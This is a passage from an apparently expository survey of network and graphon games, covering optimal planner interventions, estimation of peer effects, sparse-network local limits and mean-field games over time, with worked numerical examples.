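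As the budget grows, the optimal plan moves towards the eigenvector with the largest multiplier. When peer effects are positive, this is the leading eigenvector, which gives most weight to well-connected players. A simple heuristic is to use the whole budget to raise each player's return in proportion to their entry in this eigenvector. On the line, this raises the middle player's return by 0.612 and the others' by 0.433, and gives an average payoff about 0.01% below the optimum.

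When peer effects are negative, the last eigenvector has the largest multiplier. On the line, a plan along this eigenvector raises the end players' returns and lowers the middle player's, or the reverse. Raising linked players' returns together would waste money, since each player's extra effort would discourage the other. Galeotti and colleagues allow negative actions, so if actions cannot fall below 0, the planner has to check that the plan does not call for a negative action.

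The eigenvector heuristic is exactly optimal if every θ is zero. For positive peer effects and other values of θ, Galeotti and colleagues prove that optimal welfare is less than 1 + ε times the heuristic's welfare if

C > (2‖θ‖²/ε) · (m₂²/(m₁² − m₂²))²,

where ‖θ‖² is the average squared return. For the line and ε = 0.1, this requires a budget of about 4.9 per player, roughly twenty times the budget in the example, where the heuristic already works well. The required budget is much larger when the two leading eigenvalues are close together.

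The planner does not have to compute all the eigenvectors. Klopp and Noskov (2025), in *Low-Rank Graphon Estimation*, note that, apart from a special case, the optimal plan solves

(μ(I − (α/N)A)² − I) y = θ,

so a computer can try different values of μ and solve one linear system for each. Consider again the game with a million players, 20 links each and a contraction factor of 0.5. With μ = 8, which roughly doubles the part of θ along the leading eigenvector, a standard iterative solver needs about thirty steps. At a billion multiplications a second, that takes just over a second, so trying twenty values of μ takes under half a minute. Parise and Ozdaglar's warning that the planner's problem becomes challenging beyond a few hundred players is therefore more convincing for payoffs that are not linear-quadratic. For linear-quadratic games with sparse networks, the main obstacle is getting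 the map.

### Solving the planner's problem in the limit

The graphon version replaces the N amounts with a function y(x), which gives an adjustment for each type. If the graphon has rank r and payoffs are linear-quadratic with positive peer effects, Parise and Ozdaglar reduce the problem to r + 1 unknowns, one for each eigenfunction and one for the part of θ orthogonal to all of them, which has a multiplier of 1. The formula for y_k is the same as before, with the graphon's eigenvalues in place of λ_k/N. In a block model where members of a group share θ, the optimal plan gives each member of a group the same adjustment.

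In the two-community graphon with α = 0.8, θ = 1 and C = 0.25, the values of m_k² are about 3.75 and 1.40. The optimal plan raises returns by 0.562 in the larger community and 0.228 in the smaller one.

| Plan | Larger community | Smaller community | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | 0 | 1.683 |
| Equal split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.787 |
| Leading eigenfunction | 0.574 | 0.106 | 3.867 |
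| Optimal | 0.562 | 0.228 | 3.885 |

To apply the plan to an actual population, the planner gives each player the amount for their type, then rescales all the amounts to meet the budget exactly. For example, if 764 of 1,000 people belong to the larger community instead of 750, every amount falls by about 0.7%.

Parise and Ozdaglar prove that this plan is nearly optimal for large sampled networks. The loss in average payoff relative to the network's true optimum shrinks at the same fourth-root rate as the error in their convergence theorem. The result assumes that theorem's conditions and a bound on how fast payoffs change with actions, aggregates and θ. It also assumes that the optimal y(x) is bounded and changes at a limited rate except at finitely many jumps.

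The approach can also work for nonlinear best responses. In the earlier example with best response θ + αz(1 − z) and graphon v(x)v(y), actions are a combination of v, v², θ and the plan. For small budgets and under some limits on α and θ, the optimal plan is a combination of v, v² and θ, so the planner only has to choose three coefficients.

### When the graphon is slightly wrong

A planner who fits the graphon to data will choose the best plan for an estimate of W. Klopp and Noskov bound the resulting loss in average payoff by

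4αη(‖θ‖² + C)/(1 − αλ)³,

where η is the size of the error in the graphon operator and λ is the larger of the true and estimated leading eigenvalues. The bound holds for any population size, as long as αλ is below 1.

Suppose the planner estimates the link rate within the larger community as 0.75 instead of 0.8. The bound then allows a loss of about 1.09, more than a quarter of the optimal average payoff. The actual loss is about 0.0006, because the mistaken plan, 0.559 and 0.251, is close to the optimal one, and moving a little money between communities near the optimum has almost no effect on welfare. The same estimation error lowers the predicted action in the larger community by about 5%, so in this game it harms predictions of a plan's results more than the choice of plan.

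Klopp and Noskov also study how to estimate the graphon from one observed network. Their low-rank estimate keeps only the largest singular values of the adjacency matrix, which makes the planner's problem much smaller. The adjacency matrix already has the best achievable rate of error for standard models, so dropping the smaller singular values does not make the estimate more accurate. The low-rank estimate is useful when one network is too large to process and the planner can fit the graphon to a smaller network of the same kind.

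They also show that the fourth root in the error rates for block models is unavoidable. For any method, there is a two-community graphon for which η is at least N^(−1/4)/16 with probability at least 1/4. This lower bound comes from uncertainty about the communities' underlying population shares, so it matters less to a planner who has a census and only needs a plan for the people in it.

### A test on 80 simulated networks

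Parise and Ozdaglar tested the method on 80 networks drawn from a block model with four equally likely communities, and repeated the test for three population sizes. The two outer communities are densely connected, the two middle ones less so, and each community has a few links to its neighbours. Peer effects are positive, with α = 2.65. The standalone return is 0.1 in the first three communities and 0.25 in the fourth. The budget is 0.02 per player, so an equal split would raise everyone's return by about 0.14.

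The simulated planner has a census of each player's community, current action and standalone return, and link counts (aggregated relational data) from 10% of the players. Parise and Ozdaglar estimate the link rates from these counts, then regress each community's average action minus θ on its estimated aggregate. The slope is the estimate of α.

The table gives the average gain in welfare over an equal split, with the range across the 80 networks in brackets.

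| | N = 300 | N = 600 | N = 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal plan from the full network | 25.6% (15.4 to 61.5) | 23.0% (19.0 to 37.8) | Not reported |
| Graphon plan | 22.8% (5.6 to 59.7) | 20.8% (14.8 to 35.7) | 20.6% (17.6 to 31.5) |
| Leading eigenvector of the full network | 12.6% (−12.6 to 60.7) | 4.5% (−12.2 to 33.9) | 2.8% (−12.4 to 27.3) |
| Average number of neighbours | 18.5 | 21.6 | 24.9 |

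The graphon plan achieves about 90% of the optimal plan's gain while using far less information. It also beats the eigenvector heuristic on average, although the heuristic uses the full network. Parise and Ozdaglar point out that the method works with around 20 neighbours per player in a network of about 1,000 players, even though the theory assumes that the number of neighbours grows with the population.

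They do not report computing times, and note only that the work for the two full-network plans grows polynomially with N, while the graphon plan requires choosing four numbers regardless of population size.

Solving a limit game with similar link rates shows why the heuristic did badly. Al Taha and Parise (2023), in *Estimation of Unknown Payoff Parameters in Large Network Games*, simulate four equal communities with link rates of 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 within communities and 0.05 between neighbouring ones. Under the first study's density formula, these rates give 1,200 players an average of 24.8 neighbours, so they are probably close to the rates that study used. The limit game's two leading eigenvalues are about 0.226 and 0.201, and each belongs almost entirely to one of the outer communities.

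Targeting by the leading eigenfunction puts nearly all the budget into the first community, although the fourth has the highest standalone return. In the limit, this gives about 4% less welfare than an equal split. The optimal plan raises returns by about 0.18 in the first community, 0.22 in the fourth and 0.03 in each of the others, and gains about 19%. Galeotti and colleagues' condition guarantees that the heuristic is within 10% of the optimum only if the budget is at least about 3.7 per player, over 180 times the actual one. In a finite network, chance differences in community size and links can make the fourth community the leading one, which probably explains part of the heuristic's wide range of results.

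The study does not show how the method would perform on a real network. In it, the planner knows that the network comes from a block model, how many communities there are and who belongs to each. Every player is at an exact equilibrium of the assumed game, and the census records standalone returns θ without error, although these are rarely observable in practice. If real communities are less distinct, or a few people have far more links than their neighbours, a plan with one amount per community could lose more.

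No field study appears to have used a graphon intervention on a real population. A cheaper first test would use villages whose networks researchers have already mapped. An analyst could fit a block model to counts derived from each map, compute the graphon plan and compare it with the optimal plan on the true network. The comparison would test the network model but not the payoff function.

### Estimating payoffs from observed actions

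If the planner does not know the payoff parameters, the limit game can help estimate them. Al Taha and Parise study an estimator that needs the players' actions, their types and the graphon, but not the individual links. The analyst computes the graphon equilibrium for each candidate set of parameters and chooses the set whose equilibrium is closest to the observed actions in root-mean-square distance.

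This works only if clearly different parameters produce clearly different equilibria. Formally, there must be a constant L such that the distance between the true parameters and any others is at most L times the distance between their equilibria. Parise and Ozdaglar prove that α meets this condition in the linear-quadratic game when θ is known and all actions are positive. The estimation error then shrinks at least as fast as (log N/N)^(1/4), up to a constant.

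If every player has the same unknown θ and α, Al Taha and Parise show that the data identify both exactly when players face different aggregates. In the two-community example, the aggregates are about 1.218 and 0.414 and the actions are 1.974 and 1.331. The best-response formula gives two equations,

1.974 = θ + 1.218α and 1.331 = θ + 0.414α,

whose solution is θ = 1 and α = 0.8.

When everyone faces the same aggregate, there is only one equation to determine both θ and α. Suppose every pair has a link rate of 0.5 and everyone chooses 1.667. The parameters could be θ = 1 and α = 0.8, or θ = 0.5 and α = 1.4. If the planner raises everyone's θ by 0.5, actions rise to 2.5 in the first case and 3.33 in the second, and the planner can't tell from the original data which will happen.

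The peer effect α can also differ between communities. If θ is positive, known and common to all players, each community's average action gives one equation for its α. Al Taha and Parise simulated this case with the four communities described above and true values of 0.8, 0.6, 1 and 0.8. Over 100 runs at each population size, the estimates converged to the true values as N grew, but the data came from the model the estimator assumes. α is harder to estimate in weakly connected communities because peer effects have little influence on their actions. With θ = 1, the second community's aggregate is about 0.08 and the first's about 0.29, so the same error in average actions changes the second community's estimated α about 3.6 times as much as the first's.

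Assuming a common θ can be a serious mistake. The actions of 1.974 and 1.331 would also be an equilibrium if there were no peer effects and these were the two communities' standalone returns. An analyst who assumed equal returns would still estimate α = 0.8, and the planner would expect spillovers that do not exist. With K communities, average actions from a single equilibrium provide only K equations, so they cannot identify a separate θ and α for each community. The analyst needs other data, such as a direct measure of θ or the players' response to an earlier intervention.

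Al Taha and Parise also show that, for large enough N and with high probability, the estimation problem has a unique solution and its objective is convex near the true parameters. They leave open whether a search that starts far from those parameters will always find the solution, so starting from several points is sensible.

### Interventions that change over time

Neuman and Tuschmann extend the planner's problem to games in which returns, actions and interventions vary over time and may be random. In their linear-quadratic game, the optimal plan has the same form as before. The planner raises the part of θ along each eigenfunction by a fraction m²/(μ − m²), which is the same at every date. In the two-community example, if θ is constant over time and the budget averages 0.25 per player per date, the plan raises the part of θ along the first eigenfunction by about 54% and the part along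 the second by about 15%.

The factors are constant because actions at one date do not affect payoffs at another, so only the shared budget connects the dates. If θ varies, the planner still finds a single μ and spends more when returns are high.

They also prove that the graphon plan is nearly optimal in large networks if the optimal plan changes smoothly enough between types. For sampled networks, the loss shrinks at the fourth-root rate. For a given sequence of networks, the bound depends on the square root of the cut distance, the error in θ and 1/√N.

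For more general payoffs, Neuman and Tuschmann give conditions under which an optimal dynamic plan exists and is unique. They prove this by finding a plan and a set of actions that are best responses to each other. Such a plan generally differs from the best plan for a planner who anticipates how players will react. In the static two-community game, the mutual best response raises returns by about 0.55 and 0.32, while the optimal plan raises them by about 0.56 and 0.23. This game does not meet their concavity condition, so it is not a counterexample to the theorem, but applying the result to another game requires checking that the mutual best response maximises welfare.

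## Sparse networks, where players have few neighbours

The error bounds for graphon games shrink as N grows because each player gains neighbours along with the population. Most social networks do not grow like this. Someone who moves from a town of 10,000 to a city of a million does not end up with a hundred times as many friends. If everyone still has about 20 neighbours as N grows, the dense limit is the zero graphon, which has no peer effects.

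Dividing the sum of neighbours' actions by a smaller number than N keeps peer effects from vanishing, but players' aggregates still do not converge to a common value. In a random network with an average of 20 neighbours per player, α = 0.8 and θ = 1, dividing the sum by 40 gives the same average peer effect as in the dense example with a link rate of 0.5, where everyone chooses 1.667 in the limit. But the number of neighbours has a standard deviation of √20 ≈ 4.5, and each neighbour adds about 0.02 × 1.667 to a player's action, so a typical player's action differs from 1.667 by about 0.15, or 9%. Players with 12 neighbours choose about 1.4 and players with 28 choose about 1.95. Roughly one player in eleven has at most 12 or at least 28 neighbours, whether the population is a thousand or a billion.

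The limit model's average action is also slightly wrong. Well-connected players appear more often among other players' neighbours and choose higher actions, which raises the average to about 1.69 at every N. Each player would need about 1,600 neighbours to bring the typical deviation down to 1%.

If players respond to the average of their neighbours' actions and share the same θ, differences in the number of neighbours no longer matter. The problem returns when θ varies, because the average θ then differs from one player's neighbours to another's. If θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average among 20 neighbours has a standard deviation of about 0.065, however large the population.

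### Degrees that grow faster than log N

In between are networks where the number of neighbours grows, but more slowly than the population. Parise and Ozdaglar cover some of these by linking types x and y with probability κ_N W(x, y), where κ_N may shrink towards zero, and dividing the sum of neighbours' actions by κ_N N instead of N. The graphon game itself does not change. Their convergence theorem survives if log N/(κ_N N) tends to zero, so that the number of neighbours grows faster than log N. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error is then at most a constant times

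(log(N/δ)/N)^(1/4) + (log(N/δ)/(κ_N N))^(1/2).

The first term comes from the random types and the second from the random links. The 80 simulated networks used to test the graphon plan had κ_N = 40/N^0.8, so a population 32 times larger gives each player only twice as many neighbours. With δ = 0.05, going from 1,200 players to a million lowers the link term only from about 0.25 to 0.16, while the type term falls from 0.30 to 0.06. The graphon plan still did well in these networks, probably because it sets one amount per community and individual deviations largely cancel within a community.

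The logarithm is also the point at which isolated players disappear. In a random network where players have d neighbours on average, a fraction of about e^(−d) have none, so about N·e^(−d) players are isolated. This number is below 1 only if d exceeds log N.

### Where the mean-field limit stops working

Lacker and Soret (2020), in *A case study on stochastic games on large graphs*, determined when the mean-field limit, which replaces each player's neighbours with the whole population, is correct for one linear-quadratic game played over time. Each player steers a position that random shocks also move, and is penalised for effort and for ending far from the average of their neighbours. On networks that look the same from every player's position, the limit is correct if and only if the number of neighbours goes to infinity, and the error is at most a constant divided by that number. The result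 also appears in Soret's 2022 Columbia thesis, *Mean field games with heterogeneous players*.

The mean-field limit fails on a long cycle, where every player has two neighbours. With all the model's constants set to 1, the paper's formulas give the players' final positions a variance of about 0.59. The mean-field limit predicts 0.50, and adding players does not close the gap.

Lacker and Soret also bound how much a player can gain by deviating when everyone uses the mean-field strategy, on any network. With the same constants, a player with d neighbours gains at most √(3/d)/2. This bound is 0.19 for 20 neighbours, more than half of the mean-field equilibrium cost of 0.35, and falls to 0.01 only at 7,500 neighbours. In random networks, the bound goes to zero for every player if the average number of neighbours exceeds log N by a fixed factor. If that number goes to infinity without meeting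 this condition, the bound still goes to zero on average across players. If it stays fixed, the bound is uninformative.

In this game, each player's equilibrium strategy depends on everyone's position, because players expect their neighbours to follow neighbours of their own. But the covariance between two players' positions shrinks exponentially with the number of links separating them. Two players in a sparse network are therefore nearly independent because they are usually far apart, rather than because each link is weak, as in a dense network. Lacker and Soret did not find a limit game for the sparse case, and doubted that this case would reduce to anything as simple as a single representative player.

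### The local limit

A local limit describes a large sparse network by the surroundings of a randomly chosen player. For a given distance r, the players and links within r links of that player form a small network with the player marked as its centre. A sequence of networks has a local limit if, for every r, the share of players with each possible pattern of surroundings out to distance r converges. The limit is a random, usually infinite, network with a marked player.

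As the number of players grows, a cycle converges to an infinite line. A random network with three neighbours per player converges to an infinite tree in which everyone has three neighbours, because short loops become rare. A random network with an average of 20 neighbours per player also converges to a tree, but the number of branches varies from player to player.

The limit can greatly simplify the game when the network is regular. On a 100 × 100 grid, a player's position relative to the edges matters, and there are 1,275 distinct positions even after accounting for rotations and reflections. In a much larger grid almost everyone is far from an edge, and in the limit all positions are alike. If θ is the same for everyone, the limit game has one unknown action. Neuman and Tuschmann (2026), in *Potential Games on Unimodular Random Graphs*, use such examples to give sparse games a representative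 player, whose action is a rule that depends on their surroundings. The rule is a single number for a cycle or an infinite grid, but for a random tree it has to specify an action for infinitely many possible surroundings. The limit problem for a random tree therefore no longer depends on N, but it is still not low-dimensional.

They also extend the potential function used earlier for finite games. A sum over infinitely many players would diverge, so they take the expected contribution of the randomly chosen player instead. If the number of neighbours is capped and each player's cost is convex in their own action, a rule that minimises this potential is a Nash equilibrium.

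### How influence fades with distance

*Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs*, a February 2026 paper by the same two mathematicians, gives the general theory. Players respond to the average of their neighbours' actions. If payoffs are strongly concave in a player's own action and the contraction factor ρ is below 1, a unique equilibrium exists on any network, finite or infinite, in which each player has finitely many neighbours. For averages, ρ does not depend on the network. Most of the other results also require that no action is larger than some fixed M.

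Each round of best responses carries information one link further and multiplies the largest remaining error by at most ρ. If everyone starts at 0, then after k rounds a player's action depends only on players fewer than k links away and is within ρ^k M of its equilibrium value. Suppose the players' θs are independent. If two players are ten links apart, their actions after five rounds depend on separate sets of players, so those actions are independent too. Any correlation between their equilibrium actions must come from the remaining error, which is of order ρ^5.

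Suppose a player's best response is 0.5z + θ, where z is the average of the neighbours' actions and θ lies between 0 and 1. No player's action exceeds 2. A player's equilibrium action is the expected total from a random walk that starts at that player and adds the θ of the current player on each visit. After each visit, the walk stops with probability one half and otherwise moves to a random neighbour. Neuman and Tuschmann's linear-quadratic solution has a similar form, using the Green kernel, which gives the expected number of visits of a random walk to each player.

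On the tree with three neighbours each, the expected numbers of visits are as follows.

| Distance from the player | Number of players | Weight on each one's θ | Share of total influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the player) | 1 | 1.097 | 55% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.194 | 29% |
| 2 | 6 | 0.034 | 10% |
| 3 or more | Infinitely many | 0.006 or less | 6% |

### How many players a neighbourhood contains

To approximate one player's action, an analyst can solve the game among the players within distance r and treat everyone else's action as 0. In the example, this misstates the outsiders' actions by at most 2. The error halves with each link, and the nearest outsider is r + 1 links away, so the player's action is wrong by at most 2 × 0.5^(r+1) = 0.5^r. Setting the outsiders' actions to 1 instead halves this bound. The paper's general bound is 2ρ^r M.

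The table gives the number of players on a tree, where the surroundings grow fastest. The last column repeats the calculation with a weight of 0.1 on the neighbours' average.

| r | Players within r, 3 neighbours each | Players within r, 20 neighbours each | Error bound, weight 0.5 | Error bound, weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 21 | 0.5 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 10 | 401 | 0.25 | 0.0011 |
| 3 | 22 | 7,621 | 0.125 | 0.00011 |
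| 5 | 94 | 2,751,221 | 0.031 | 0.0000011 |
| 10 | 3,070 | 6.8 × 10^12 | 0.00098 | 10^(−11) |

If each player has three neighbours, 3,070 players are enough to guarantee an error below 0.001. If each has 20 neighbours, the same guarantee requires more players than there are people on Earth, and 7,621 players still guarantee only an error of at most 0.125. The guarantee is therefore most useful when players have few neighbours or peer effects are weak.

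Networks with many overlapping links do better than trees because their neighbourhoods grow more slowly. On a square grid, where everyone has four neighbours, 221 players lie within distance 10 of a given player, compared with 118,097 on a tree where everyone also has four neighbours.

The bound is also loose when players have few neighbours, because the random walk often doubles back before it gets far. On the three-neighbour tree, the largest possible error is already below 0.001 at r = 7, which includes 382 players, and falls to about 0.00003 at r = 10. With 20 neighbours, the walk rarely doubles back, and the largest possible error at r = 3 is about 0.11, close to the bound.

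These are worst cases, in which every outsider's θ is high. If the θs are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average action is 1, and setting the outsiders' actions to 1 makes most of the errors cancel. The typical error is then about 0.004 with 20 neighbours each and r = 1 (a calculation with 21 players), and about 0.002 with three neighbours each and r = 3 (22 players). The errors don't cancel if similar people live near each other, because a whole district of outsiders may then have high θs.

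Cirant and Redaelli (2026), in *On the unimportance of distant players in sparse stochastic differential network games*, prove a related result for games over time. They replace the behaviour of everyone beyond distance r from a player with arbitrary behaviour, and bound the change in that player's equilibrium path for a time horizon of any length. Players' costs need not depend on an average of neighbours, so the errors from many outsiders can add up, and the bound includes a sum over all players at distance r. Each outsider's influence must therefore shrink with distance faster than the number of outsiders grows. This holds if others' effects on a player's marginal cost are weak enough compared with the curvature of the player's own cost.

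### Putting local solutions together

If every player solves the game on their own surroundings and plays the resulting action, the combined profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the whole game. *Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs* gives

ε = 2ρ^r M(L_a + 2L_z),

where L_a and L_z are the largest effects on the payoff of a unit change in the player's own action and in the aggregate. In the example with r = 10, this formula allows an ε of about 0.02. The true figure is far smaller. Each action is within 0.001 of equilibrium, so each player misses their best response by at most 0.0015, and a linear-quadratic payoff then falls by about a millionth.

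The PPAD-hard games with three neighbours per player fall outside this result because they violate the contraction condition.

An analyst who has the whole network can compute the equilibrium with much less work by running best responses on all of it. With a million players and three neighbours each, eleven rounds take 33 million multiplications, whereas the local method reaches the same accuracy by solving a million separate games of up to 3,070 players. The local method is useful when mapping the network costs more than the computation. To estimate the average action in a city where people have three relevant contacts each, a researcher could pick 300 residents at random and trace their contacts out to distance 3, which involves at most 6,600 people. If the θs are independent, the sampling error in the average is about 0.02, ten times the typical error from ignoring everyone further away.

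The calculation can even be exact if the researcher observes some actions. The boundary of a set of players consists of the members who have a neighbour outside the set. If the boundary players' equilibrium actions are known, repeated best responses among the other players in the set converge to their exact equilibrium actions, without any information about players outside it. A district that deals with the rest of a city through a dozen people could be studied this way. But a new policy would also change those dozen people's actions, so observations from before the policy would no longer be enough.

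### Convergence to the limit game

The paper proves that if a sequence of networks, together with the players' θs, has a local limit, then the equilibrium actions converge too. For example, the average action in the finite games tends to the expected action of the marked player in the limit game. The theorem assumes that ρ < 1, that actions are bounded and that every player has the same set of available actions. It gives no rate of convergence because the rate depends on how quickly the players' surroundings settle, which can be arbitrarily slow.

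The decay of influence gives a rate of convergence for one kind of network. In a random network of a million players with three neighbours each, only about 0.3% of players have a loop within distance 5. The network around every other player matches the limit tree out to that distance. For those players, the finite equilibrium differs from the equilibrium on a tree with the same nearby θs by at most 2 × 0.5^6, or about 0.03.

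An analyst can also start from a limit network and cut finite games out of it. The paper proves that this procedure converges when the limit network can be broken into finite pieces by removing an arbitrarily small share of its links. An infinite grid meets this condition because large square blocks have few links between them compared with the links inside them. The three-neighbour tree does not, because a large share of the players in any finite piece of it are on the boundary.

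### Networks with hubs

Local limits cannot describe a network with very large hubs. In a star, a randomly chosen player is almost certainly one of the outer ones, and everyone else is within two links. The player's neighbourhood out to distance 2 is therefore the whole network, so it does not converge as N grows.

Several extensions of graphons allow for hubs. *Learning Sparse Graphon Mean Field Games* (2022) uses L^p graphons, which can take values above 1 and so give some types far more links than others. *Learning Mean Field Games on Sparse Graphs* (Fabian, Cui and Koeppl, 2024) points out that every player's number of neighbours still goes to infinity in that model, and that it covers only power laws with exponents between 0 and 1.

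They use a graphex instead, a function like a graphon but with types running from 0 to infinity. Players with low types form a core, and their neighbour counts go to infinity as the network grows. Players with high types form a periphery, which keeps gaining players. Each peripheral player has a finite number of neighbours, almost all in the core. In a comparison of networks with about 15,000 players and 50,000 links each, a graphex network had nearly the same distribution of neighbour counts as a sample from the photo-sharing site Flickr, including a few very large hubs. A standard random network of the same size had no such hubs.

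The solution combines the two approaches. Core players have so many neighbours that their aggregates become deterministic in the limit, as in a graphon game. For a peripheral player with two neighbours, the average of the neighbours' states stays random in the limit, so the model tracks a probability for each possible set of neighbours' states. Fabian and colleagues prove that the core has an equilibrium and that the approximation improves as the network grows, with a small share of players exempt from the equilibrium condition.

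A graphex does not suit a village where everyone has between three and twenty contacts, because that network has no core. It also does not suit a village where a few hubs reach everybody but ordinary people mostly deal with each other. In the second village, an analyst who can observe the hubs' actions can hold those actions fixed, as in the boundary calculation, and model everyone else using their local surroundings.

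## Games played over time

Many network games last more than one round. A household may be healthy or infected, a firm may or may not have adopted a technology, and what each does today affects its state tomorrow. If each of N players can be in m states, the population has m^N possible joint states, or about 10^9 for 30 players with two states each. A player's best action can in principle depend on the entire joint state.

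If players are interchangeable, only the number in each state matters, which leaves 31 possibilities in this example. Counting helps less with more states. Thirty players with ten states each have 10^30 joint states and about 212 million possible counts, and 1,000 such players have about 3 × 10^21 possible counts. On a network, counting is not enough, because it also matters which players are linked.

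### The mean-field loop

Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006) and Lasry and Lions (2007) independently proposed replacing the players with an infinite crowd. In their mean-field games, no single player affects the crowd and independent random moves average out, so the share of players in each state follows a predictable path. Each player needs to know only this path, the date and their own state. But the path also depends on what the players do, so an equilibrium is a path that reproduces itself. The usual way to look for one is a loop:

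1. Guess the path of the crowd.
2. Solve one player's control problem against that path, working backwards from the last date.
3. Assume everyone follows this solution, and compute the resulting path forwards from the first date.
4. Revise the guess and repeat until the two paths agree.

For example, suppose each player is in place A or place B at dates 0, 1 and 2, and 80% start in A. At dates 1 and 2, a player's payoff falls by the share of the population in the same place. Between dates, each player chooses a probability p of moving, which lowers their payoff by p²/2.

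Let a₁ and a₂ be the guessed shares in A at dates 1 and 2, and suppose both are above one half. Being in B instead of A at date 2 saves d = 2a₂ − 1, so a player in A at date 1 moves with probability d. Being in B from date 1 onwards saves

D = (2a₁ − 1) + d − d²/2,

where the last term is the value to a player in A of still being able to move later. At date 0, players in A move with probability D, or 1 if D is larger than that. Nobody in B moves. The resulting crowd is

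a₁ = 0.8(1 − D) and a₂ = a₁(1 − d).

If the analyst first guesses that 80% stay in A, everyone in A leaves, so the new path has nobody there. If the analyst uses that path as the next guess, everyone goes to A, and the loop then alternates between an empty A and a full one. Moving the guess only a fifth of the way towards the new path each round stops this. After ten rounds the guess is within 0.001 of the equilibrium, in which about 59% of players are in A at date 1 and 54% at date 2.

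### One control problem per type

In a graphon mean-field game, each type of player responds to its own weighting of the population. Caines and Huang developed the theory in *Graphon Mean Field Games and the GMFG Equations* (2020). The loop stays the same, except that each round requires solving one control problem per type.

Suppose the players in the example belong to the two communities from earlier sections, with 75% and 25% of the population and link rates of 0.8 within communities and 0.1 between them. A player's cost is now the share of the whole population that is linked to them and in the same place. If 80% of each community starts in A, the share in A falls to 62% and then 56% in the larger community, and to 68% and then 64% in the smaller one. Members of the smaller community have fewer links, so they have less reason to move.

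With K groups, each round requires solving K control problems. With a continuum of types, the analyst can use a grid of types, which works well if the graphon and the players' incentives change gradually from type to type. As in static games, low rank reduces the number of unknowns. If each player faces a single weighted average, a graphon of rank r gives r unknowns per date, so 50 dates and rank 2 give 100 unknowns. The analyst must still solve a control problem for every type that faces a different path.

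Linear-quadratic games can have explicit solutions. *Stochastic Graphon Games with Memory* (Neuman and Tuschmann, 2024) separates such a game along the graphon's eigenfunctions, even when payoffs depend on past actions. One application is lending between banks, where a loan affects a bank's reserves after a delay.

### A guarantee for most players

*Extended Graphon Mean-Field Games in Discrete Time* studies a model with finitely many dates and states and a continuous range of actions. Players respond to others' actions as well as their states. At date t, the aggregate for type u is

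Z_t(u) = ∫ W(u, v) Σ_x φ(x, π_t(v, x)) μ_t(v, x) dv,

where μ_t(v, x) is the probability that a player of type v is in state x, π_t(v, x) is the action that player takes there, and φ measures its effect on others. The paper proves that an equilibrium exists if payoffs are concave enough in the player's own action, the effects of actions on aggregates are weak enough, and the model changes continuously from type to type. Unless transition probabilities are linear in the action, the required curvature grows with the number of dates and states.

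To apply the result to N players, the paper assigns player i the equilibrium strategy of type i/N. It proves that for any ε and p above zero, if N is large enough, at least a fraction 1 − p of players can gain at most ε by deviating. The theorem assumes that the finite networks converge to a continuous graphon in cut distance with the players in a suitable order, that the equilibrium strategy changes at a bounded rate between types, and that players differ only in their links. It doesn't specify how large N must be.

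Caines and Huang's theorem covers every player, but it requires a stronger form of convergence. *Linear-Quadratic Graphon Mean Field Games with Common Noise* (2024) repeats their point that cut distance gives too little information about the links of each type.

The September 2026 version of the extended model includes a numerical example in which traders sell off their holdings and push down prices for the traders linked to them. It uses a damped loop with 50 types, 50 dates, 50 possible trading rates and either 101 or 201 possible holdings. With 101 holdings, one round evaluates about 12.6 million combinations, so an ordinary computer can run even the maximum of 500 rounds.

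In one network, a hub containing 20% of the traders is linked to everyone outside it, and there are no other links. Traders in the hub face heavier selling pressure than the rest, and the two groups end up with different holdings. Because everyone within a group faces the same pressure, solving two control problems instead of 50 would have been enough. The example solves only the limit game and doesn't compare it with a finite population of traders. The existence and approximation theorems don't cover the hub network because it has jumps.

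### Long horizons can make the limit misleading

The main objection to these models is that the limit game may be a poor guide to the finite one, or may be too hard to solve. *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (Yardim, Goldman and He, 2024) proves that both problems occur in some games with interchangeable players. In these games, payoffs and transition probabilities change at a bounded rate as the crowd changes, and the payoff at each date lies between 0 and 1.

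Let H be the number of dates, and let L be the largest factor by which one step of play can multiply a difference between two crowds when everyone keeps to the same strategy. If all N players use the mean-field equilibrium strategy, no player can gain more than a constant times

H²(1 − L^H)/((1 − L)√N)

by deviating. When L = 1, the bound is of order H³/√N. When L is above 1, it grows exponentially with the horizon.

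Yardim and colleagues also construct a game that behaves this badly. It has six states and two actions, and its mean-field equilibrium is unique. Unless N is at least proportional to 2^H, every player in the finite game can gain by deviating from this equilibrium, and the gain is proportional to H, which is as fast as total payoffs can grow.

In this game, the crowd repeatedly divides between left and right. The mean-field crowd stays evenly split, but a finite crowd starts slightly unbalanced, and the transition probabilities multiply the imbalance by five every two dates. With a million players, the initial imbalance is typically about 0.05 percentage points, and after about ten dates everyone is on the same side. With a billion players, this takes only about four dates longer.

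The finite game still has a simple strategy that works well over a long horizon. Yardim and colleagues point out that if everyone uses it, a player who deviates gains on average at most order (log N)/H per date. An analyst who solves the limit game won't find this strategy, because the limit has no imbalance to respond to.

If the crowd does not affect transition probabilities, L is at most 1 and the bound no longer grows exponentially. This is true of the example with places A and B, where congestion affects costs but not a player's chance of moving. The remaining bound of H³/√N, even ignoring its constant, is still weak. No player can gain more than H in total, so the bound gives no information until N exceeds H⁴, which is 6.25 million players for 50 dates.

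Yardim and colleagues also study stationary equilibria, in which the crowd no longer changes and players discount each further step by a factor γ. If one step of play never increases the difference between two crowds, the gain from deviating with N players is at most of order 1/((1 − γ)³√N). Without that condition, and for γ above about 0.71, the worst-case gain shrinks no faster than N^(−log₂(1/γ)). At that rate, halving the gain takes about 96 times as many players when γ = 0.9, and about 6 × 10^20 times as many when γ = 0.99.

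### The limit game can be PPAD-complete

The same paper proves that computing the mean-field equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two dates and transitions that do not depend on the crowd. This holds when the allowed gain from deviating is ε divided by the number of states, for a fixed constant ε. For stationary equilibria, finding a distribution of the crowd across states that a given strategy leaves unchanged is only one step of the calculation, but it is already PPAD-complete at a similar accuracy.

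The problem remains PPAD-complete when payoffs are linear in the crowd's distribution, provided the required accuracy is part of the input. The proof turns any two-player game into a mean-field game. Each half of the crowd plays the role of one player, and each person moves to a state that stands for one of that player's strategies. At the second date, they receive the expected payoff of that strategy against the other half. The shares of each half in the different states are that player's mixed strategy.

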